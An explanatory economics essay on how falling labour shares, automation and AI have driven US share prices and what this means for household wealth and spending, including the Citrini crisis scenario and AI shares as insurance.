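From 1989 to 2017 the value of American shares per person grew 7.2% a year after inflation, or about sevenfold altogether. The growth breaks down like this:

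| Source of the rise | Part of the total | Contribution to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Income moving to shareholders, mostly from workers | 40% | 2.9 points |
| Economic growth | 25% | 1.8 points |
| Investors wanting less extra return for risk | 21% | 1.5 points |
| Lower interest rates | 14% | 1.0 point |

On its own, growth of 2.9% a year for 28 years would have more than doubled share prices. Between 1952 and 1988 the market grew only a third as much as it did in those 28 years, and economic growth accounted for all of the increase. People who bought shares in 1989 did well partly because the labour share fell, and it cannot fall for ever. Someone who takes the average return since 1989 as normal will therefore expect too much from shares.

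The 40% estimate is uncertain. An earlier version of *How the Wealth Was Won*, by Lettau, Ludvigson and Greenwald, put the figure at 54%. That version measured a $23 trillion rise in the value of non-financial companies, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on the method.

In *Why People Disagree About What Drives Stock Prices*, Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2026) show that estimates of what shares are really worth differ almost entirely because researchers use different forecasts of long-run returns. Nobody can observe those forecasts, so Fama's joint hypothesis problem applies to any attempt to work out how much each cause contributed to a rise in share prices.

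Still, *What Drives Stock Price Fluctuations?*, an NBER paper by the same three economists, finds that American companies' values rise and fall mainly because of changes in the cash that investors expect, not in the return they require. Falling labour shares therefore seem likely to have contributed a lot to rising share prices, whatever the exact figure.

### Automation and the return to wealth

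*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) connects automation with inequality through the return on wealth. When companies automate, they want more machines, so somebody has to save more to pay for them. In the paper's model, families eventually spend or lose their fortunes, so savings respond less to a higher return than in many textbook models, and the return stays higher for good. In those textbook models, a slightly higher return brings in all the savings needed, and the return soon drops back to its old level.

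People who already own wealth gain most from a higher return. A fortune that earns 5% a year, all of it reinvested, grows 4.3-fold in thirty years, and one that earns 6% grows 5.7-fold. Workers' pay can stagnate even as technology improves, because the higher return makes machines more expensive to finance and so uses up some of the productivity gain that would otherwise have raised wages.

Interest rates fell for decades while companies were automating, but Moll, Rachel and Restrepo argue that the return on productive assets, such as businesses, rose. They consider safe bonds the wrong measure of returns.

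This conflicts less than it seems to with Greenwald and colleagues' finding that investors came to accept lower returns, because the two studies largely measure different things. If a factory that cost 100 to build used to earn 8 a year and now earns 10, the return on the money spent building it has risen from 8% to 10%. If its market value rises to 125, somebody who buys it today still earns only 8%. The previous owners, rather than new savers, get the benefit through the higher price.

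If buyers did require a higher return, share prices would rise much less. Suppose profit's share of output rises by two percentage points, which raises the example share's dividend from 5 to 5.83, but the required return also rises from 8% to 8.5%. The share is then worth 106 instead of 117. Large-scale automation could therefore make owners richer through higher yearly income without a huge rise in share prices.

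### Why has the labour share fallen?

Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated in 2013 that about a third of the published fall in the American labour share came from the way the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated self-employed people's pay.

The measured labour share also depends on how statisticians treat research. American statisticians used to treat it as a running cost, but since 2013 they have counted it as an investment. Suppose a company produces 100 and pays 60 in wages, of which 10 goes to researchers. Under the new method it produces 110, including 10 of new research, so its measured labour share falls from 60% to under 55%. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that changes of this kind account for essentially all of the American decline. Barr accepts that measurement explains part of the fall but thinks a downward trend remains after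 adjusting for it.

Whoever is right, this part of the decline cannot explain high share prices. Reclassifying research gives shareholders no extra cash.

Pay in shares makes the labour share harder to measure. Andrea Eisfeldt, Antonio Falato and Mindy Xiaolan found that counting this pay fully removes a substantial part of the decline in the labour share since the 1980s. Official figures generally record it only when workers receive the shares or use their options, so they miss shares that companies have promised but not yet handed over. In a boom, the figures can instead overstate pay. If an engineer was promised shares worth 100 and they are worth 200 when the engineer receives them, the statistics usually show 200 of pay, though the company gave up only 100 when it made the promise.

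The case for automation as a cause of the falling labour share is stronger for some machines than others. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowers the fraction of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. But America added only about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so robots alone account for little of the fall. Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute about half of the worldwide decline to cheaper equipment in general, including computers. Their explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, and in 2020 Andrew Glover and Jacob Short concluded from international data that it probably isn't.

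Market power is a different explanation, and it doesn't require any company to change how it pays people. Suppose two companies each produce half of total output. The first pays 70% of its output to workers and the second pays 40%, so the overall labour share is 55%. If customers move until the first produces 30% of the total and the second 70%, the overall share falls to 49%. *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025), which reviews this research, cites a finding by Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent that the labour share in American manufacturing fell by 20 percentage points, all of it through shifts of this kind between businesses.

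The review also reports that companies' markups, the amount by which they price above cost, rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Those figures are disputed, and James Traina found a much smaller rise when he counted marketing and management as costs. The shift towards companies with low labour shares is better established than the reason for it. Customers may have moved to those companies for their better technology, rather than because the companies shut out rivals.

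Globalisation fits part of the American evidence. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found that the labour share fell most in industries facing more competition from imports, which suggests that companies moved their labour-intensive work abroad. But simple trade theory implies that this would raise the labour share in the countries that received the work, whereas China's labour share also fell. The remaining possible cause is weaker unions. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in 2020 that workers' loss of bargaining power explains the American pattern better than market power does, since profits rose without companies investing more.

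These causes probably reinforce one another. A company that automates can grow at its rivals' expense, and workers who fear automation or relocation have less power to ask for a raise. The cause matters to investors mostly because it affects how long profits will last. A new government could strengthen unions within a few years, but companies are unlikely to return to the production methods of 1980.

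### Has AI lowered the labour share yet?

AI cannot have caused most of the decline in the labour share, which was well advanced before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It is more plausible that AI caused the fall over the past year, but the evidence is mixed.

If AI were replacing workers across the economy, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported that Barr said in November there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far and some evidence of AI adding jobs. It also reported that AI may already be substituting for younger, less experienced workers in some sectors.

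Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records in 2025 and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. Higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring spree of 2021 could explain some of the fall, although the researchers made comparisons within companies to allow for such shocks. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours, even in workplaces that had adopted chatbots. Both studies use data from before the AI agents of 2026, which can finish much longer tasks, so neither is a good guide to the coming years.

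Young workers also earn too little to change the national labour share much. If people under 25 receive 5% of all pay and lose a tenth of it, a labour share of 53% falls by less than 0.3 percentage points.

The AI boom may have lowered the labour share more through Nvidia's profits than by replacing workers. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit was $33.4 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $134 billion at an annual rate. American businesses outside farming produce roughly $24 trillion a year. If all the extra profit counted as part of that output, and pay stayed the same, the increase alone would have lowered the labour share by about 0.3 percentage points. Some of Nvidia's profit comes from sales and production abroad, so the effect is uncertain.

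A decline of this kind could easily reverse. If data-centre companies stopped ordering chips, Nvidia's profits would collapse and the labour share would rise, but workers would be no better off.

Who gains from AI may depend on competition. Barr described one future in which AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" and the gains are widely shared, and another in which a handful of companies keep them. Cheap AI would be bad for the shares of AI developers, but it could still lower the labour share if the companies that use it replace staff and keep the savings. In that case, investors who hold the whole stock market would gain, while those who had bet on AI developers would lose.

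### Do share booms change pay and hiring?

High share prices could also lower the labour share, by making it cheaper for companies to raise money for machines that replace workers. Suppose a machine costs 100, lasts five years and saves a company 27 a year in wages. If investors require a return of 12%, the machine has to save 27.7 a year to be worth buying, so the company keeps the worker. If a boom lowers the required return to 10%, the machine has to save only 26.4 a year, so the company buys it.

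Cheap money also helps companies to expand and hire, however. In early 2000, with technology shares at their peak, unemployment was about 4% and the labour share was 63.9%, near the top of its post-war range. Internet start-ups spent much of their investors' money on staff and advertising. Unemployment was again 4% in late 2026, but the labour share was 11 percentage points lower and technology companies were spending mostly on chips. Two booms are far too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the labour share depends more on what companies spend cheap money on than on how cheap it is.

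Overpriced shares can even make workers cheaper. If staff accept shares priced at 100 but really worth 60, existing owners give up only 60 to pay them. A bubble therefore does not necessarily favour machines over people, at least at companies whose employees like to be paid in shares.

Most companies also don't seem to respond much to share prices. The Minneapolis Fed's *Volatile stocks, stable capital spending, and the role of factorless income* describes how companies' capital spending has stayed fairly smooth while their market values swung widely. If each swing reflected a large change in the return investors required, capital spending should have swung too. Niels Gormsen and Kilian Huber collected the returns that managers say they require from new projects, and found that managers adjust them slowly and only partly when the cost of raising money changes.

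The AI boom may be an exception, but the hyperscalers have funded most of their construction from their existing businesses, not by selling shares at high prices. AI spending could still squeeze pay if companies cut staff to help fund data centres. Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025, in a year when its capital expenditure rose by more than half. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the cuts to company culture and said that neither money nor AI was the reason. His statement doesn't settle the matter, because executives have an interest in how such decisions look, but the timing alone doesn't show that spending on data centres caused the cuts.

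## What happens to households when share prices rise and pay lags?

A worker who owns shares can gain from the stock market while losing income at work. Whether the household gains overall depends mostly on how many shares it owns, and most American households own few. The Federal Reserve estimates share ownership by wealth group every quarter in its *Distributional Financial Accounts*.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Shares held, third quarter of 2025 | Part of the total | Average per household |
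|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | $13.3 trillion | 24% | $99 million |
| Rest of the top 1% | $15.0 trillion | 26% | $12 million |
| Next 9% | $20.9 trillion | 37% | $1.7 million |
| Next 40% | about $6.8 trillion | 12% | $127,000 |
| Bottom half | about $0.6 trillion | 1.1% | $9,000 |

The averages and the dollar figures for the bottom two groups are rough estimates based on an assumed 134 million households. The bottom half's share was still 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve.

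Ownership is somewhat less lopsided than the table suggests, because the figures include shares in private companies, which few people can buy, and leave out workplace retirement accounts such as 401(k) plans. The Federal Reserve estimates that the top 0.1% of households own only 1.2% of the money in such accounts, and the rest of the top 1% own 10.6%.

Shares also matter more to households than they used to. They made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the dot-com peak, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

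### Two households

Suppose share prices rise 20% and pay falls 5%. One household earns $50,000 a year and holds $20,000 of shares, about twice the average for the bottom half of households. It gains $4,000 once and loses $2,500 a year, so the gain covers the lost pay for about 19 months. Another household earns $200,000 a year and holds $2 million of shares. It gains $400,000 once and loses $10,000 a year, so the gain covers the lost pay for 40 years.

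If the pay cut lasted thirty years, it would cost the first household about $28,000 in today's money, discounted at 8% a year. The household would need $140,000 of shares, nearly three times its yearly pay, to gain that much from a 20% rise in share prices. The bottom 40% of earners hold $1.7 trillion of shares and earn $1.8 trillion a year, according to Fortune (2026), so on average they hold about one year's pay in shares. Many of them hold less than that, because the group includes retired people with little pay and large portfolios, who raise the average.

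Hourly pay is still rising slightly after inflation, so a 5% fall would be harsher than anything that has happened so far. But if pay kept lagging output per hour by about one percentage point a year, within five years it would be about 5% lower than if it had kept up.

### Sellers gain and buyers lose

The $4,000 gain is also less certain than it looks. Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Asset-Price Redistribution* that a household's gain from higher prices depends on what it sells and when, rather than on what it holds. Suppose investors start to accept a lower return, and a share that pays a dividend of 5 a year rises from 100 to 120. An owner who never sells still gets 5 a year and is no better off. An owner who sells gets 20 more, and the buyer pays 20 more for the same dividends.

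Most workers buy shares for decades before they sell any. The household with $20,000 owns 200 shares at $100 each. Suppose it buys 50 more every year for thirty years, then sells them all evenly over twenty years of retirement. If the price stays 20% higher throughout, the household pays $1,000 a year more while it is working and receives $1,700 a year more in retirement. Because the retirement money comes so much later, the household is about $10,500 worse off when both amounts are discounted at 5% a year, even though its account shows a gain of $4,000 on the day the price rises.

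Fagereng and colleagues measured these gains and losses using records of Norwegian households' transactions from 1994 to 2019. They found that rising asset prices moved resources from the young to the old and from the poor to the wealthy. The size of the effect may be different for American shares, because most Norwegian household wealth is in housing.

Their reasoning covers price rises that leave dividends unchanged. If dividends also rise 20%, new buyers get more for their money than they would if only prices rose, and existing owners are richer even if they never sell. But the extra dividends can come out of workers' pay, as Greenwald and colleagues estimate for much of the rise since 1989. A young worker with few shares therefore gains much from a boom only when economic growth drives it.

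### How much of the gain do shareholders spend?

Workers can still benefit indirectly if shareholders spend some of their gains on things that workers produce. The *wealth effect* is the change in household spending caused by a change in wealth. It is hard to measure because good economic news raises both share prices and spending.

Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, estimated how much share wealth the residents of each American county held, then checked whether jobs and pay grew faster in counties with more of it after the national market rose. Jobs and pay grew faster in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants, but not in industries that sell to the whole country, such as manufacturing. That pattern suggests that local shareholders were spending more, since a county doing well for other reasons should have gained in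 both.

The results imply that people spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. At that rate, the household with $2 million spends $12,800 more a year after the 20% rise, and the one with $20,000 spends $128 more. Across the roughly $57 trillion of shares in the table, a 20% rise adds about $360 billion of spending a year, a little over 1% of GDP.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that a 20% rise in share prices increases the country's total pay by at least 1.7% and hours worked by at least 0.7% within two years, unless the central bank raises interest rates to prevent it. For someone who earns $50,000, 1.7% is $850 a year, about a third of the loss from the 5% pay cut. That condition matters in 2026 because the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates when share prices peaked.

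The estimate of 3.2 cents per dollar is an average over past booms. If gains go mainly to people who are already very rich, they may spend less than that, and local businesses would benefit less.

### Does the top tenth do half of all spending?

Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, estimates that the top tenth of households by income accounted for 49.2% of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1989 (Bloomberg, *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending*, 2025). Zandi wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that these households earn more than $275,000 a year. Zandi later estimated that spending by the top fifth rose 4% after inflation in the year to early 2026, while spending by everyone else did not rise (Fortune, 2026).

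Moody's estimates this spending indirectly. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, explains that Moody's uses data on financial wealth to estimate how much each income group saves, then subtracts that from the group's income to get its spending. If Moody's underestimates a group's saving, it therefore overestimates the group's spending by the same amount, and vice versa. For example, if the top tenth has an income of 100 and saves 40, but Moody's puts its saving at 20, its estimated spending is 80 instead of 60.

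Surveys that ask households what they spend put the top tenth's share much lower, at 23% in 2024. But they pick up less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts and probably miss most billionaires. An experimental government measure, which adjusts the survey results to match the national accounts, puts the share at 25.7% in 2023, slightly below the 26.3% of 2000. Beacon Economics, a consulting firm, calls a similar claim by Zandi about the top fifth "almost certainly wrong" in both level and trend.

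Half of all spending does look like too high a share for the top tenth. If the top tenth received 40% of all income after tax and everyone else spent everything they earned, the top tenth would have to spend one and a half times its income to account for half of spending. Rich people can spend more than their income by selling shares or borrowing against them, but 13 million households are unlikely to do so on that scale every year. The trend is doubtful too. Horwich reports that Dallas Fed researchers, using a variation of the Moody's method, put the top fifth's share of spending at an average of 57% from 2020 to 2025 and at 53% as early as the 1990s.

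The true figure for the top tenth is probably between a quarter and a half. The county estimate is a better guide to how a fall in share prices would affect spending, because it does not depend on how much each income group spends.

### When share wealth holds up spending

Lost pay usually reduces spending more, dollar for dollar, than lost share wealth does. Economists call the fraction of an extra dollar that someone spends the *marginal propensity to consume*. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) describes a model in which some of the workers who lose income to automation live in households that have little wealth and cannot easily borrow, so they have to cut their spending sharply. Most shares belong to other households.

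Rising share prices can hide the effect of lagging pay on household spending for a while. Suppose companies pay workers $100 a year less and shareholders $100 a year more, and investors expect this to last forever. If investors require an 8% return and expect the extra dividends to grow by 3% a year, those dividends are worth $2,000 today. Shareholders who spend 3.2 cents a year of each extra dollar of wealth then spend $64 more a year. If the workers used to spend $90 of the lost $100, total spending falls by only $26 a year.

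Now suppose investors decide that the higher dividends will last only five years. The extra share wealth drops from 2,000 to about 420, and shareholders' extra spending drops from 64 to about 13. Total spending is now 77 lower than before the shift. Workers' pay has not changed since the first step, so this further fall comes from the change in investors' expectations.

The fall in share prices by early December 2026 was too small to do this. The S&P 500 had fallen 6.7% by then. If all the shares in the table lost that much permanently, spending would fall by about $120 billion a year, or 0.4% of GDP. A 20% fall would lower total pay by at least 1.7%, if the county estimates hold for falling as well as rising share prices. The losses would differ greatly between workers, because companies tend to cut hours by dismissing some people and leaving everyone else's hours unchanged.

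### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published an imaginary memo from June 2028, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), in which the loss of pay and the fall in share prices reinforce each other. Its argument has five steps:

1. AI becomes good enough to do much of the work of well-paid office staff, and companies begin large layoffs in early 2026.
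2. Profit margins and share prices rise at first, and the S&P 500 comes close to 8,000 in October 2026.
3. Laid-off workers spend less, and machines buy nothing. The damage is large because the top tenth of earners do more than half of consumer spending.
4. Companies respond to weak sales by buying more AI and cutting more staff, in a loop with "no natural brake".
5. People who lost high salaries default on their mortgages. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

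According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), share prices fell soon after the memo came out, in perhaps the first market dip partly caused by a "self-published work of fiction".

Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied that the memo ignored basic economics and that companies were adopting AI too slowly for such a collapse (Lichtenberg 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, in *Labor, Despite AI*, modelled much cheaper adoption and a ninefold increase in workers' exposure to AI over twenty years. Long-run unemployment stayed below 6.5%, because workers retrained and remained useful alongside AI. This result is reassuring about the 2040s but less so about a shock that arrives within two years, before many people can retrain.

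Most economists in a survey covered by the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* expect AI to speed up growth only slightly. They consider rapid progress unlikely but think it could destroy millions of jobs. AI has kept improving quickly, so the possibility of rapid progress probably deserves more weight than they gave it. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's economic effects in July 2026.

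**Lost spending.** When a company replaces workers with AI, the money it used to pay them goes to other people, who can spend it. Suppose a company replaces staff who cost 10 with AI that costs 4. The 4 goes to chipmakers, builders and electricity suppliers, and the other 6 goes to the company's owners or, through lower prices, to its customers. Total spending falls only if these people spend less than the workers did. They probably would, as the earlier example suggests, but the drop in spending is much smaller than the lost pay. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) raises a related problem for investors, since the cost savings that might justify high share prices could also sharply reduce consumer demand.

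The memo's claim about the top tenth is weaker, partly because it relies on a figure like Zandi's, which is probably too high. According to Cointelegraph, the memo's typical victims earned about $180,000, so many of them would not have been in Zandi's top tenth unless someone else in the household also had a good income.

Governments can replace the demand lost when pay falls. Workers receive roughly half of the country's income, so a 5% fall in all pay would cost them about 2.5% of GDP a year. The Daily Star's *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* points out that Western governments spent more than 6% of GDP on support in the pandemic and output recovered quickly. It adds that officials wary of inflation and already running large deficits may not be willing to do this again. Rapid automation would also raise the demand for computing and so its price, which would make some workers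 cheaper than AI again.

Unemployment was still only 4.0% in November 2026. Share prices did peak in October, as in the memo's scenario, but none of the likely causes of the fall began with customers losing their jobs. The end of the scenario therefore looks less likely to happen on the original timetable, though it could still happen more slowly.

### AI shares as insurance

If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, workers could protect themselves by owning AI shares. The economist Andrew Chen uses this idea in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) to explain why AI shares cost so much.

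In the model's main example, each year brings a small chance of a sudden leap in AI. The leap raises the economy's total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' dividends rise 3.2-fold, lifting their share of all dividends from 15% to 32%, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%. AI shares therefore pay out most when the household most needs the money.

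| Yearly chance of the leap | Price of AI shares, as a multiple of dividends | Price of other shares, as a multiple of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

These figures leave out the risk that such a leap kills everyone, which would lower the value of the insurance. If the argument is right, AI shares are expensive partly because buyers accept a lower average return in exchange for protection, as people do when they insure a house. That part of the price is neither a bubble nor a forecast of ordinary profits.

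The size of this effect is unclear because nobody knows the yearly chance of such a leap, and the price of AI shares doubles relative to others only when that chance is around 1%. AI agents also wrote most of the paper, and Chen admits in the preface that one of its propositions, about households that block AI development, is wrong as stated. The pricing argument does not depend on that proposition.

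Few workers can buy enough of this insurance. Suppose the household that earns $50,000 fears a 25% pay cut lasting thirty years. The cut would cost it $12,500 a year, a loss worth about $141,000 today. If AI shares rose to 3.2 times their current price, each dollar invested in them would gain $2.20, so the household would need about $64,000 of AI shares to cover the loss. That is more than three times the value of all the shares it owns. According to *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, by economists at the Boston Fed, workers who fear losing their jobs to AI have a reason to save more, but only if they have money to spare.

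The protection also tends to miss the workers who need it. The ten largest mutual funds in 401(k) plans have on average 38% of their money in technology and communication companies, according to Fortune (2026), so many retired people own a lot of AI shares even though they have no pay to insure. AI has so far put more pressure on young workers, who have had little time to save.

Even a worker with enough money could not buy all the shares that matter. Chen's model assumes that founders and early investors keep much of the ownership of AI. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 let the public buy shares in one leading developer, but nobody can buy shares in companies that do not exist yet. Shares can also lose value when a worker needs them as insurance. In the Citrini scenario, people lose their jobs and the stock market falls by more than a third. Nvidia's shares lost nearly half their value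 in six weeks in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with jobs.

Because private insurance covers so few people, some economists want the government to provide it. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) proposes *universal basic capital*, a stake in productive assets that everyone would receive from birth. Autor and Thompson prefer this to a basic income, which needs continuing political support, because owners would collect dividends from the machines that replaced them.

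Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed a fund that would collect 2.5% of large companies' market value each year, paid in shares, according to Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*. On AI-related companies worth $25 trillion, that would be $625 billion a year. But investors would expect to lose 2.5% of their holdings every year, so they would pay less for the shares. With a required return of 8% and growth of 3%, share prices would fall by about a third, and the fund would then collect about $420 billion a year, or $1,200 per American. The amount would also shrink whenever share prices fell.

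Robert Litan proposes insurance for displaced workers in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Workers would receive money if they lost their jobs, whatever happened to share prices.
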